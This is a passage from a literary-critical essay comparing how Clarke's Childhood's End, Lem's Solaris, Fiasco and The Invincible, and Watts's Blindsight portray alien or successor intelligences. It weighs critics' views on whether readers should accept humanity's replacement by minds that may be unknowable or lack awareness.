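Samuelson describes the Overlords as "psychologically human" and the Overmind as "totally alien". Karellen is patient, curious and rather funny. He learns some Finnish to tease Stormgren, a Finn, and disobeys orders by letting Stormgren glimpse him once. The Overlords keep a museum of objects from many worlds. They have separate selves and a word for "I". They can't join the Overmind because their evolution has led them into what Clarke calls a "cul-de-sac". Literariness' *Analysis of Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End* (2025) adds that they have watched other species depart many times and must go on watching for ever. They envy those species and pity the people they have to deceive.

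Clarke reveals almost nothing about the Overmind's inner life. On the Overlords' planet Jan sees a mountain blaze with colour and turn into an enormous blue ring, without knowing that he is looking at the Overmind. Karellen believes it is the sum of many races and is trying to extend its powers and awareness, but he warns that "it is only a theory". Nobody in the book knows whether the Overmind is happy or cares about anything, or whether any part of Jeffrey survives in it.

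Jeffrey's dreams come closest to showing the change from inside. In *Wow! Wait, What?* (2012), the novelist Jo Walton praises them as a marvellous poetic sequence, and a reader can share some of the boy's pleasure in seeing other worlds. But he has these dreams at the start of the change, when he still has a family and a dog, so they don't show what it is like to be one of the dancers.

Since the Overmind has no character to admire, readers who accept the ending probably do so largely because the Overlords envy those who can join it. These readers reason that if beings far cleverer than we are want so much to join the Overmind, joining it must be worth a great deal. This reasoning is weak because the Overlords don't know what joining is like either, and have seen only how powerful the result is. They are also unreliable. As Samuelson notes, they first claim to have come to stop humanity destroying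 itself, later admit that the Overmind sent them, and later still admit that they have been studying the change for their own purposes.

Readers' affection for the Overlords can also count against the merger. Candelaria, in *The Overlord's Burden*, quotes the critic Stephen Goldman, who thought that "many, many readers" would choose the Overlords' fate over humanity's. Nobody seems to have tested this claim, but the preference is easy to understand. Candelaria explains that the narrative returns to the Overlords more and more often and ends with Karellen, whereas readers see the changed children only from outside and learn to fear them. A reader who would rather be Karellen hasn't found the Overmind attractive, and may just have adopted Karellen's sad patience about a change that happens to others.

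Some readers give the Overmind and the children motives that the novel doesn't state, and these tend to match how the readers feel about the ending. Encyclopedia.com's guide to *Childhood's End* calls the Overmind a "benevolent supreme being", although Karellen mentions only its wish to grow. Candelaria makes the opposite mistake when he calls the killing of the plants and animals "juvenile sadism", since sadists enjoy what they do and these children show no feeling. LitCharts also supplies a motive, describing the children as only absorbing energy.

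### Consolations, and what is missing

Clarke softens the loss partly by making the successors our own children, so the end of the species resembles something that happens in every family. The narrator remarks that Rashaverak's advice to George might have suited any parent in any age. Literariness likens humanity to salmon that spawn and die, but salmon leave offspring of their own kind. Hank Greely, writing in Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi*, compares the new species to cicadas, which transform in their billions and fly away. He recognizes that the comparison fails because cicadas leave eggs that start the cycle again, whereas the new species never comes back.

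Clarke also presents the change as a promotion. The Overlords are in a cul-de-sac, which suggests that the children's road leads somewhere. The NYU essay *Childhood's End: Human Nature and Utopia* recounts how first reading the novel led one reader to a conclusion that the reader "did not like but felt compelled to accept", as an Isaac Asimov story about a planet-wide mind had done earlier. The essay then disputes the premise behind that conclusion, because evolution has no goal and no ladder to climb. If there is no ladder, the only clear sense in which the Overmind stands higher than people is that it is more powerful, a standard by which Wells's Martians also stood higher.

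Stormgren, George, Jan and Karellen are all resigned to the change as inevitable, and Samuelson thinks the book's elegiac tone comes largely from this. He hears "an orthodox religious ring" in the way they come to regard the inevitable as somehow good. Yet by Karellen's account the change was never inevitable. Few races get through this stage without help, which is why the Overmind sent him. The mind that gains from humanity's end has arranged it, whereas in Rosny's story the Earth dries up without anyone planning it. Jan grants that people left alone might well have blown themselves up, but he still wishes they could have had "a chance of standing on our own feet".

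Jan is also a consolation, because his calm helps the reader stay calm. He has chosen to stay, he admires the Overlords, and he keeps describing what he sees until the end, which in the novel's words "repudiated optimism and pessimism alike". But Jan has already lost everyone he knew and has no child among the dancers, and George, as a father, would probably have described the scene differently.

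Nobody in the book consents. The children are too young to be asked, and one of them is still in a cot. Karellen explains himself to the parents only when it is too late for them to act. The visitors in *The Harvest* at least make each person an offer. Karellen describes himself as "only a civil servant" who did not shape the policy, and Candelaria observes that this excuse lets him disclaim any guilt. The danger that humanity faced is a better defence. It could justify stopping wars and guarding people from powers they couldn't control, but Karellen never shows that merging the children into something else was the only way to save them.

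The reader also gets no evidence that the new state is good for those who enter it. Karellen tells the parents that they have given birth to something wonderful, which, according to SparkNotes, is little comfort. Clarke could have had Jeffrey send his parents a message after the change. It would have reassured many readers, though a suspicious one might have wondered whether it really came from Jeffrey. Instead, Jan sees that the children's faces are expressionless. This isn't evidence that they are happy, though it doesn't prove that they are unhappy either, because a mind so changed might have no use for expressions.

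### The disclaimer and Lewis's letter

The first edition carried a disclaimer just after the title page: "The opinions expressed in this book are not those of the author." The NYU essay takes it to refer to Karellen's verdict about the stars, since Clarke spent his career promoting space exploration. Samuelson thinks the novel almost forces the reader to choose between lonely reason and a mystical surrender of the self, and guesses that Clarke suspected science fiction readers would accept neither. The explanation about space travel is simpler. It is also more likely, because Clarke was chairman of the British Interplanetary Society when he wrote the book. If that explanation is right, the disclaimer doesn't show whether he approved of the merger.

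Even on space travel, Clarke may have disagreed with his book less than the disclaimer suggests. According to *Human Destinies*, a chapter on his fiction, he rarely imagined people founding a galactic empire and regularly predicted that they would die out or evolve into something else.

C. S. Lewis had condemned the worship at the end of *Star Maker*, but he loved *Childhood's End*. His copy came from the American writer Joy Davidman, who knew Clarke and later married Lewis. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *Love Seeds Over Literature* (2015) prints the letter Lewis wrote her on 22 December 1953. He told her he had at last found a modern author who understood that some things may have "a higher claim than the survival or happiness of humanity". Davidman showed the letter to Clarke. According to the Mythopoeic Society's *Narnia to Space Odyssey*, Clarke wrote in January 1954 to ask if he could use an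 extract on the British edition.

The blurb on Penguin Random House's current edition of *Childhood's End* quotes Lewis praising the idea of "a higher claim on humanity than its own 'survival'". In the letter, Lewis also ranked human happiness below the higher thing, whatever it was, but the blurb leaves out the word "happiness". The omission makes the claim much easier to accept, because plenty of people would agree that a species can owe something more than staying alive.

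One of Lewis's two comparisons is to Christ's demand that his followers put him before father and mother. The other is to the *Aeneid*, where some of the Trojans go on to Latium and the rest stay behind in Sicily. In both cases the people who leave choose to go and have some idea of what they are leaving for. Jennifer, in her cot, has no choice and no idea what she is leaving for. Lewis's confidence that a higher claim exists and deserves obedience came from his faith, not from the Overmind. He thought Clarke's ideas about the higher level were neither very new nor very profound, and wished Clarke had left it a mystery.

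He told Davidman that the book's first climax had brought him to tears. The lines he quoted are about the toys a child has left behind and the moment when New Athens blows up. The grief of human parents was at least part of what moved him.

Lewis wanted only one change in the book's conception. Clarke hints that the Overlords are jealous and may one day revolt, and Lewis found this motive banal. He would have preferred them "totally resigned", in an eternal melancholy like that of the great poets in Dante's Limbo. This change would have removed almost the only sign that anyone might ever resist the Overmind, and made the ending even easier to accept.

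### Triumph or tragedy

Readers who see the ending as a triumph usually focus on where the children are going. LitCharts's note on the last chapters finds "a hopeful vision of a future, liberated humanity", though it concedes that this new humanity consumes the Earth. *The Americans who married C.S. Lewis and Arthur C. Clarke*, a post on the blog From the Heart of Europe, praises the book for its massive shift of consciousness into transcendence, ten years before the hippies. Samuelson reports that mainstream reviewers in 1953 also valued the religious theme above the technology, but he thought the book's mysticism turned readers away from real speculation towards wish-fulfilment.

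Other readers focus on those left behind. Kirkus Reviews' *Appreciations* sums up the plot as "the virtual kidnapping of the planet's children" by a devilish pied piper. *Clarke's Utopian Vision* (2010) calls the novel sombre and its ending bittersweet. It contrasts the book with *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Clarke's more hopeful variant, in which aliens transform a single astronaut, who returns to Earth as the Star-Child.

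Candelaria traces the sorrow to the end of the British Empire. He sees the Overlords as idealised colonial officials who speak perfect English, govern through local institutions and are fond of the people they rule. He reads the book, written a few years after Indian independence, as a defence of British rule in which the administrators sacrifice themselves for subjects who then outgrow them. The parallels are certainly there, since Karellen himself discusses the British in India. But a simple defence of empire would hardly show art and science declining under the Overlords, or give Jan his regret.

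Greely also thinks the Overlords are the true subjects of the tragedy and Karellen is its saddest character. But he draws a very different colonial parallel, comparing the humans to the indigenous peoples of America and Australia, whose children Europeans removed to boarding schools. He doubts that Clarke intended this. The officials who took those children often claimed to be acting for their good. We know this was false partly because some of the children grew up and described what had happened to them. Clarke's children never do, so nobody can check Karellen's claim in the same way.

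A reader's age may matter too. Greely first read the novel as a teenager. When he reread it as the father of two grown children, Rashaverak's advice to George struck him hardest. But age can't explain the whole disagreement. Walton says her husband has thought the ending happy since he was twelve, and that she has been horrified by it for just as long. She believes Clarke meant the ending to be positive but also saw the horror in it. She thinks the best character is George, who dislikes seeing his own children become more alien than the aliens.

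## Lem: aliens that cannot be understood

In Clarke's *Childhood's End*, nobody knows what the Overmind is like, but the Overlords can at least talk about it. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) gave his readers no such go-betweens. He thought that most stories about meeting aliens show people meeting themselves, and that an honest one would show people failing to understand the aliens. They fail in *Solaris* (1961), where the alien is an ocean, in *His Master's Voice* (1968), where people have only a signal, and in *Fiasco* (1986), where a planet's inhabitants refuse to answer.

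### Familiar islands

Lem had a low opinion of most other science fiction. In *Lem at Amazon*, a short piece prompted by Steven Soderbergh's film of *Solaris*, he said that writers almost always assume the aliens are playing some kind of game with us, usually war, and that sooner or later we can learn its rules. *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds* (Barnouw, 1979) reports a further complaint from his essays, that writers who invent a planet across the galaxy tend to give it earthly laws, and so rediscover the far-off islands of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He also thought that most of them ignore that scientists have found no civilisations elsewhere, and go on inventing human-like ones. He thought cosmologists made a similar mistake by looking for civilisations that resemble ours, which might be why they had found none. If we ever did discover reason elsewhere,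 it might differ so much from ours that we wouldn't want to call it reason.

The silence is weak evidence for this, since an empty galaxy would be just as quiet. But the complaint about the fiction doesn't depend on the silence, and it applies to Lem's own early novels. In *The Astronauts* (1951), bloodthirsty Venusians plan to invade the Earth, and Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, calls them a mere projection of human beings. The aliens in *The Magellan Nebula* (1955) also react like people, and Lem has a scientist in the book apologise for it. He had changed his approach by the time of his story "Invasion", in which spores fall to Earth and grow into pear-like forms. Scientists work out how the forms develop and what conditions they need, but never what they are for.

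### A century of Solaristics

The planet Solaris circles two suns in an orbit that should be unstable, but something keeps correcting it. The only candidate is the ocean that covers most of the surface, a kind of living jelly weighing about seven hundred billion tons. Biologists think the ocean is a primitive organism, a single enormous cell, while physicists think it must be highly evolved because it can control gravity.

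A new science, Solaristics, develops to settle the question. Researchers lower instruments into the ocean, and it rebuilds them, so nobody can say what the readings mean. The signals range from nothing to surges that nearly blow the equipment apart. The ocean copies parts of the submerged machines for two years, then ignores them. When a rocket crashes and its nuclear fuel destroys the ocean's jelly within two and a half kilometres, the ocean doesn't react. It also forms crystalline domes and shapes like ruined cities, which the Solarists name and catalogue without learning why it makes them.

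In the station's library, the narrator, a psychologist named Kris Kelvin, leafs through theories about the ocean. Some mathematicians believed their instruments had picked up parts of its endless monologue about the nature of the universe. A later generation decided that it had no mind at all. Others called it senile and described its creations as tumours, and Kelvin compares these critics to rejected suitors taking revenge. One administrator thought the ocean had no more noticed people than an elephant notices the ants on its back, and so wanted to build bigger machines. Kelvin thinks 78 years of research have not advanced the subject at all.

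He has more respect for two heretics. Grastrom, a self-taught eccentric, claimed to find the shape and limits of the human body even in the equations of relativity, and concluded that people could never make contact with any non-human civilisation. Muntius called Solaristics a religion in disguise, with Contact as its heaven. He argued that even if the ocean shared what it knows, its values and meanings would lose all substance in a human language. Their criticism also applies to Kelvin's own thesis, which compared recordings of human grief and despair with electrical discharges from the ocean. A newspaper reported it under the headline "The Despairing Jelly".

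Grastrom claims too much. Our bodies may have shaped how we began to do physics, but that doesn't mean our physics describes only us, and physicists in the novel correctly detect that the ocean controls the planet's orbit. People eventually learn a fair amount about Solaris. By the eleventh chapter, Kelvin is sure that the ocean is alive, that it acts and even that it thinks. But nobody discovers what it wants or whether it feels anything, which anyone judging a successor to humanity would need to know.

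### The visitors

When Kelvin arrives at the research station, one of its three scientists has just killed himself. The men had bombarded the ocean with X-rays, and about a week later each of them began waking up beside a living person drawn from the most painful part of his memory or fantasy. Kelvin's visitor is his young wife Rheya (Harey in the Polish), who killed herself ten years earlier after he walked out on her. She doesn't know that she died, and her dress has no fastenings. In a panic, he shuts her in a rocket and fires it into orbit. Another Rheya appears, with no memory of what happened to the first. Over the following weeks she works out what she is, then lets the other men destroy her to set Kelvin free.

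Snow, the station's expert in cybernetics, explains the visitors in the novel's best-known speech. He says explorers claim to be seeking other civilisations but really want an ideal image of their own: "We have no need of other worlds. We need mirrors." Contact, he says, has now shown them parts of themselves they can't bear to look at. Jarzębski similarly thinks that in the book Lem was testing mankind rather than the ocean.

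Snow doesn't stick to his own principle. Later, drunk and sobbing, he gives the ocean a very human motive, suggesting that it may wish the men well and want to please them but not know how. Mojsiewicz (2015), in *The Alien as the Other*, is more careful, saying only that what the men experience as torment is probably something totally different for the ocean.

Audiences have also looked for human stories in *Solaris*. Some American reviewers called Soderbergh's film a love story set in space. Lem hadn't seen it, but he answered that a book about a man's love for a woman would not have had the title *Solaris*. According to Culture.pl's *Lem's anti-contact story*, he had also fumed at Andrei Tarkovsky's earlier version and accused the director of using his book to film *Crime and Punishment*. Most readers probably mind the death of Rheya far more than anything people do to the ocean, including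 the nuclear accident. The ocean made her and may be just as conscious as she is, but she has a face and can say that she is afraid. This gives the inflation claim limited support. It suggests that readers' concern follows human likeness even within a single book, but they may also care more about Rheya because she is a main character and has most of the best scenes.

### A message without a key

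In *His Master's Voice*, Lem leaves out even the alien's body. The narrator, an American mathematician named Peter Hogarth, joins a secret project at a military proving ground in the desert to decode a stream of neutrinos from space. The scientists turn one fragment into a recipe for a strange substance, and for a time Hogarth fears that it could be used to make a weapon. They never learn whether the recipe was the point of the message, or whether anybody sent the message at all. Jarzębski describes their hypotheses as diverging but equally unprovable.

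Hogarth compares the signal to an inkblot test, in which people see whatever is already on their minds. He starts his argument with his own character, in which he finds irrational and almost diabolical traits, and with his failure to get close to anybody. When we try to share another person's feelings, he says, "we can only imagine ourselves, and at that in a vague and imprecise way". If we cannot infer the feelings of colleagues who eat at the same table, we have no chance of inferring those of the senders of a neutrino beam.

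Hogarth's argument is too gloomy about colleagues, who often misread each other but can ask questions and be corrected. The scientists can't ask the senders anything, so the argument works better for aliens than for the human beings he drew it from. A reading can also reveal something about the reader and still be correct. An army that hopes for weapons will tend to see one in the recipe, but the recipe yields the same substance whoever follows it. As on Solaris, people can find out what the alien thing does without learning its purpose.

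### Fiasco

In *Fiasco*, the failure to understand aliens leads to harm. *Fiasco by Stanisław Lem* (Heller, 2022) describes how the ship *Hermes* approaches Quinta, a planet with technology at roughly the human level. The captain, Steergard, agrees with the ship's priest, Father Arago, that the crew will go home if the Quintans don't want contact. The Quintans jam the planet's radio frequencies and answer no signals. The crew collects some objects from space that look military, and builds an elaborate theory that rival Quintan powers are in an arms race much like Earth's in the twentieth century.

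Everything that happens next seems to confirm the theory. The crew sends down an unmanned probe, and four missiles, which may be weapons or probes, rise to meet it. The crew's probe, programmed to avoid capture, blows itself up and destroys the missiles too. The men blame the Quintans. When a large mass suddenly forms near the ship, they decide they are under attack and destroy Quinta's moon as a show of strength. The Quintans interfere, the fragments hit the planet, and the men blame them for that as well. The Quintans then invite the crew to land, the crew suspects another betrayal, and the *Hermes* shatters the ring of ice around the planet. Steergard finally tells the Quintans to communicate or die, though he privately doesn't mean it.

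They respond, and a pilot named Mark Tempe goes down alone. The ship will attack if he misses a regular radio call. He finds living things that look like a cross between a tree and a fungus, and gets so absorbed that he forgets the time. The ship opens fire. The things he was looking at may have been the Quintans.

Each step makes sense to people who assume that the other side thinks as they do. On that assumption, silence means hostility, and a threat should make the enemy cooperate. The threat does get an answer, so the two sides must share some logic, if only a preference for not dying. But the crew treats this small overlap as complete understanding. Stapledon's Fifth Men could make no sense of the Venerians, held this against them, and eventually killed them all. Steergard's crew is sure that it understands the Quintans, and it kills them all too.

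Heller points out that the crew never considers that the Quintans may simply want to be left alone. This guess also assumes a human motive, since it draws on how we would feel with a strange ship overhead, but it is much safer. If the crew had gone home and been wrong, both sides would have missed a chance to talk. Father Arago understands the Quintans no better than the captain does, but his rule that contact must be voluntary on both sides doesn't depend on understanding them. The astronauts in Lem's earlier novel *Eden* (1959) reach a similar conclusion. They find a planet whose hidden rulers are killing off the results of a failed genetic experiment, but they leave after one of them argues that a war of liberation would soon have them shooting anybody who resisted.

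### If the ocean inherited the universe

Lem seldom shows aliens of this kind replacing humanity. The ocean stays on its planet, the senders of the signal never arrive, and on Quinta people do the destroying. The comic tales of *The Cyberiad* (1965) do take place in a universe that people no longer run, but he filled it with robots. Jarzębski explains that in these stories human expansion is long over and the robots abhor human beings, yet life among them goes on much as it does among us. They have tyrants and meddling inventors. So although Lem criticized human-like aliens, he gave humanity's successors human minds. He was writing satire and didn't offer them as a forecast.

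*Solaris* contains one hint of supersession. Near the end, Kelvin describes a god he could believe in, one who makes mistakes, creates things that lead to horror, and "saves nothing, fulfils no purpose". Snow wonders whether the ocean might be an early stage of such a god. Its intelligence may grow enormously, and the whole literature of Solaristics may record only its infancy. Kelvin is delighted, because everything the ocean has done now looks like the behaviour of a small child. Snow disowns the idea at once, with good reason, since it is another comparison like those that have failed for a century.

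Suppose he was right anyway, and the grown ocean fills the universe after humanity has died out. Jarzębski calls the ocean a giant for whom there are "neither plurals nor pronouns". Because there would be only one of it, there would be no friendship or families, but it would endlessly produce vast, intricate structures that rise and collapse. This could be a good future if such works are valuable even when nobody enjoys them. If value requires somebody to enjoy it, readers can't tell whether the future would be good, because Lem never reveals whether the ocean enjoys anything.

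Nobody knows what the ocean's existence is worth, so nobody could justify handing it the universe by claiming that its future would compensate for the loss of humanity. Sensible people don't exchange the house they live in for a sealed box just because it could contain a palace. A reader can therefore withhold judgement about the ocean's life, as the evidence requires, and still firmly oppose replacing people with it. The same uncertainty is a reason to treat the ocean with care. If it may be able to suffer, the scientists needed a better reason than curiosity to fire X-rays at it, and none of them seems to ask whether this hurts it.

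Kelvin, though, does reach a judgement at the end of the book. He flies down to one of the ocean's old formations and holds out his gloved hand to the waves. A wave folds itself around the glove without touching it, and after several repetitions the ocean seems to lose interest. Sitting on the shore, he feels himself become one with the "dumb, fluid colossus", and "it was as if I had forgiven it everything". The ocean has caused hundreds of deaths, and his forgiveness isn't based on any new knowledge of it, since he has only repeated an experiment that others had analysed a century before.

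Kelvin's sense of peace may come from beauty. Jarzębski credits the critic Maciej Szybist with observing that Lem's characters begin to accept an alien world as soon as they have experienced it aesthetically. Jarzębski adds that when the meaning of such a world stays hidden, beauty may be the only way left to unify one's impressions of it. This explains well how Kelvin comes to feel at peace, but it gives a reader no reason to feel the same. Lem gave the ocean silver spheres, crystal flowers and flocks of foam wings that fly towards the sun. People would probably forgive it less if it had the same powers but produced only grey scum.

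Lem could also produce the opposite feeling. In Kelvin's dreams, an unseen hand gives him a face and a companion, but then its caress turns into innumerable crawling fingers and he and the companion dissolve into worms. The paper *Revisiting Solaris* argues that the novel conveys otherness through bodily emotions such as dread, and that its reasoned discussions engage with otherness only superficially. If so, readers learn from the novel how it feels to face something utterly strange. But Kelvin's feelings swing from horror to forgiveness while he learns little more about the ocean, so neither feeling is much of a guide to whether the ocean would deserve the future. His forgiveness is also awkward for the inflation claim, because the ocean, like Rosny's ferromagnetics, gains a kind of acceptance without a recognisable mind.

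### Incomprehensibility as a device

Lem wanted to avoid personifying the ocean in any way, but the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay doubts that any writer could. *The Book is the Alien* (Csicsery-Ronay, 1985) argues that Lem "cannot create a truly alien creature", because readers see the planet only through the language of a human observer. Their only sign of an alien intelligence is that human explanations of it fail. Lem had to construct that failure, and Csicsery-Ronay finds the method in Lem's own criticism. Lem admired Kafka's *The Castle*, which readers can take either as a mockery of heaven or as the only picture of heaven available to fallen people. Kafka supplies every clue that the book has a meaning but withholds whatever would settle what that meaning is. Lem presents the ocean in the same way, so its mystery is an effect he created, much as Clarke created Karellen's charm.

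Lem seems not to have minded this analysis, since he cites the article approvingly in *Lem at Amazon*. But the analysis weakens any lesson about real aliens, because the experiments failed only because Lem decided they would. He stipulated that scientists would understand nothing after a century of study, just as Stapledon stipulated that telepathy would let his travellers understand everyone they met.

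Critics disagree about the ending, much as Solarists disagree about the ocean. Stephen Potts sees Kelvin as an empty slate, finally ready to receive the universe on its own terms. Patrick Parrinder compares him to Gulliver, who came home from his last voyage preferring horses to people, and calls him the victim of a romantic obsession. Csicsery-Ronay finds a contradiction in the hopeful reading. If human minds can only see themselves, Kelvin can't have discovered his limits by meeting the ocean, and if he did discover them that way, contact succeeded. After the crew beamed a recording of Kelvin's waking thoughts at the ocean, the visitors they destroyed stopped coming back, which is some evidence that contact did succeed. But Csicsery-Ronay thinks readers have no standard outside the book for choosing between the two views of Kelvin.

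Barnouw offers the best answer to the charge. She says the intelligence in Lem's fiction may be alien to us "radically, though not incomprehensibly". In his essays Lem admitted that people can't help starting from a human point of view, and asked only that they treat it as a working hypothesis and keep questioning it. On this account the ocean is a warning against settling for the first comfortable explanation. The crew of the *Hermes* needed this warning, and readers can accept it without believing that understanding is impossible.

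Mojsiewicz defends a stronger position. She borrows the term "radical alienness" from the philosopher Bernhard Waldenfels, who applies it to things that call into question whether interpretation is possible at all. In his view, to domesticate the alien is to abolish it. The trouble is that no discovery could then count as understanding an alien, so the claim that aliens are beyond understanding would be true by definition. If a Solarist correctly predicted what the ocean would do next, a follower of Waldenfels could reply that the Solarist had only domesticated it.

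The two devices still don't mislead in the same way. If an author makes a successor kind, readers have a reason to welcome it, and they may apply that reason to successors that aren't kind. An unknowable successor gives them no reason either way, although awe can take the place of one. The ocean is also an extreme case. It has no rivals, mates or young, and one theory in the novel holds that it went straight from a chemical soup to controlling its planet, without passing through any of the stages of life on Earth. A species that had to compete and raise offspring might well be baffling in most respects, but people could start from what they had in common with it.

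## Successors with no inner life: The Invincible and Blindsight

Nobody in *Solaris* can tell whether the ocean feels anything, but in *The Invincible* (1964) Lem left much less doubt that the swarm ruling the planet Regis III feels nothing. It consists of tiny machines, each with hardly any brain, and it took over the planet without ever wanting it. The aliens in Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006) are far cleverer than people and still experience nothing. The ferromagnetics, the Overmind and the ocean might enjoy their existence, but the swarm and Watts's aliens can't, so a reader who accepts either as humanity's successor can hardly be doing so for its sake.

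### The flies of Regis III

The *Invincible* is a space cruiser that lands on Regis III to look for its missing sister ship, the *Condor*. According to a plot summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, the *Condor*'s crew appear to have died of natural causes. Then one of the searchers comes back with no memory, and a cloud of sparkling black crystals attacks a prospecting party. Rescuers find most of the party in a stupor and four men missing.

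As Hayles (2020) recounts in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, a scientist named Lauda proposes that a ship from another star landed on the planet millions of years ago. The travellers died, but their machines survived and began to compete with the local life and with one another. The machines could build altered copies of themselves, so natural selection could work on them. They ran on sunlight, and smaller machines needed less energy, so over the ages the successful ones shrank to the size of flies. One of these machines can do very little alone, but a swarm can generate an electromagnetic field strong enough to reduce men to the mental state of infants. The swarm also defeats the Cyclops, the crew's great fighting machine.

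No fly needs to understand what the swarm is doing. Hayles compares the flies to a school of fish escaping a predator. Each fish responds only to the four or five nearest to it, so the fish in most danger ends up steering the whole school. The children's change in Clarke's novel looks like progress, but few readers will see the flies' victory that way, because the flies won by using less energy than their rivals.

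The captain, Horpach, leaves it to his first officer, Rohan, to decide whether to risk another man to find out if any of the four is still alive. They are almost certainly dead. Hayles points out that the gamble is thinkable because the crew believe every person is unique and trust their shipmates to do everything possible to save them. None of this applies to the swarm, which can replace any fly with another just like it. She describes the struggle as one between different values as well as different forms of life. But the swarm doesn't value anything. It has traits that helped it survive, but mould has such traits too, and they don't amount to values. She also suggests that humans may be kindergarteners among the universe's "adult civilizations", but Regis III has no civilization.

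Rohan crosses the planet on foot and comes to believe that "not everything everywhere is for us" and that people should leave the planet alone. Hayles takes this as Lem's own challenge to human-centred ethics, and it probably is, but Rohan's conclusion is modest. He is deciding what people may do on Regis III, not who should hold the future. He can object to destroying the swarm without wanting it to replace humanity, and revenge would be pointless because the flies never meant any harm. His conclusion allows that some things are for us, so if the swarm ever reached a human city, he could fight it without contradicting himself. Even the journey on which he reaches this conclusion makes sense only if four particular men matter more than any number of flies.

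### Clever and unaware

The aliens in *Blindsight* are harder to dismiss as a natural force. Late in the twenty-first century, the spaceship *Theseus* finds a vast artefact called Rorschach far beyond the planets. The creatures inside it, which the crew call scramblers, have many jointed arms around a central mass. One of them hides from the crew in plain sight by moving only while their eyes jump from one point to another, when the brain shuts out the view. It can detect their nerves firing from across the room. The ship's biologist, Robert Cunningham, argues that this can't be an instinct, since scramblers had never met eyes like ours, so the creature must have invented the trick on the spot. He is most frightened by how stupid the trick was, because it fails as soon as several people are watching. He concludes that the scrambler was an inexperienced youngster.

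In a long passage addressed to "you", Watts sets out the case that such creatures would be better off without awareness. A hand begins to move before its owner has consciously decided to move it, so the conscious self only learns of the movement afterwards and wrongly believes it was the cause. Scientists find their best ideas after they stop thinking about the problem, and pianists play worse when they attend to their fingers. Watts answers the objection that pianists practise consciously for years by arguing that software also learns from experience, so conscious practice is only one way to learn. On this account, awareness began when brains that modelled the world started to model themselves. It used up time and energy, and it persisted much as parasitic DNA does, without benefiting its host.

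The crew's linguist, Susan James, objects that natural selection would have removed awareness if it were so harmful. Jukka Sarasti, the commander, replies that a trait only has to beat the available alternatives, and that humans are like flightless birds on an island with no real rivals. Sascha, one of several personalities who share James's head, argues that the brain uses so much energy that awareness must be good for something. Cunningham suggests that evolution may already be getting rid of it. Sarasti's reply explains how a useless trait could last for a while, but it doesn't show that awareness is useless. People know that flightless birds are vulnerable because rats and cats reached their islands, but the only unaware rivals in this argument are Watts's inventions.

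Awareness also starts the conflict. A scrambler that intercepts human broadcasts finds them highly structured but full of remarks about enjoyment and appreciation, which it can't translate into anything useful. The most likely explanation is that somebody designed the broadcasts to waste its effort, so it treats human speech as an attack. The scramblers mistake small talk for hostility, much as the crew of the *Hermes* in *Fiasco* mistake silence for it, though the scramblers feel no hostility themselves.

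The narrator, Siri Keeton, lost half his brain to surgery as a boy and gets along with people by observing and imitating them. He alone survives the mission, and he spends years falling back towards the Sun, listening to the radio when he wakes. He can't remember when he last heard music. Most of what he picks up is traffic control, though he sometimes hears a nearly panicked voice from a ship that others are chasing. He suspects that the vampires have taken over. The vampires, including Sarasti, are a barely self-aware species of human predator that people brought back from extinction through genetic engineering. Cunningham had already wondered whether powerful people who lack empathy were starting to lose awareness too. If so, humanity would be superseded by its own descendants, and nobody could say when it happened.

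Keeton tries to accept this by calling it "the righting of an ancient wrong" and saying that the vampires are reclaiming their birthright, but he struggles to take comfort in the thought. It shouldn't comfort him much, because by his own account the vampires were on their way to feeling nothing, and they would then be unable to enjoy what they had reclaimed.

Watts can't keep human feeling out of his descriptions of the scramblers either. When Cunningham takes a tissue sample from a captive, Keeton describes it exposing its belly like a resigned victim. Cunningham remarks that it helps not to think of them as people. Later two captives flee towards Rorschach with their faces turned to it "like flowers to the sun", and the ship's guns cut them to pieces. Readers may well feel sorry for them, even if Sarasti is right that scramblers have no inner life.

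### What the science supports

In the novel's long appendix, *Notes and References*, Watts says he hopes to convince readers he isn't crazy, and cites well over a hundred sources. He draws mostly on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's *Being No One* and the psychologist Daniel Wegner's *The Illusion of Conscious Will*. He cites the physiologist Benjamin Libet for the claim that the body starts to act first, and adds a "but see" pointing to two later papers. But Libet's subjects were making simple movements at moments of their own choosing, which is very different from making a decision such as whether to emigrate.

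In 2006, while Blindsight was being copy-edited, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people made better complex decisions through unconscious thought. Watts welcomed the study as support, but a large replication attempt in 2015 found no such advantage. He also cites an experiment in which clever fruit flies lost out to dull ones when competing for food. He admits that this shows a disadvantage of intelligence, which the novel treats as separate from awareness.

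Cunningham's remarks about apes also come from real research. Orangutans consistently recognise themselves in mirrors, whereas chimpanzees, which have larger brains for their size, do so only about half the time. Watts suggests that self-awareness might be a phase that cleverer animals outgrow. He then concedes that humans don't fit the pattern, "if it even is a pattern", and with so few species it probably isn't. Failing to recognise itself in a mirror also doesn't mean that a chimpanzee can't feel pain.

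Watts often moves between self-awareness (having a sense of oneself) and experience (feeling anything at all). His best evidence concerns self-awareness. But a creature with no notion of "I" could still suffer from hunger or enjoy warmth, and then it would matter what happened to it. To give the scramblers no inner life, Watts has to stipulate that they lack experience as well.

The studies also concern unconscious processes in animals that are conscious the rest of the time. They show that a good deal of thinking goes on without awareness, and perhaps that awareness interferes with some of it, but not that a creature with no awareness at all could build a starship. Watts doesn't claim otherwise. He describes the book as a thought experiment, and he thinks the people who assume that awareness is useful are "probably right" and hopes they are.

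### The same city twice

Readers' acceptance of a successor may depend more than they notice on whether it has experiences. Two imaginary planets can show this. People have died out, and their successors have built cities on both planets. In one city on each, a string quartet rehearses in a hall by the river. Afterwards the players argue about whether the slow movement dragged, and the cellist storms off home. Every sound and movement is the same on both planets, but on the first the players hear the music and the cellist is really annoyed, while on the second nobody hears or feels anything.

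A visitor could attend every rehearsal on both planets without finding a difference, and the players on both would say that they love the piece. A reader who knows only what the visitor knows has to judge the two futures alike. On learning that the players on the second planet have no inner life, many readers would probably still welcome the first future but feel that the second had lost almost everything. If so, they had accepted the first partly because they assumed that somebody was enjoying the music and conversation.

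*Blindsight* contains a smaller version of the same test. Keeton receives a letter in which his father says he loves him and rambles about the past. "I treasure every word," Keeton writes. But Cunningham had argued that a creature with no awareness could write letters home and imitate real feelings. If Keeton learned that such a creature had written this letter, he would hardly go on treasuring it, even though every word would be the same.

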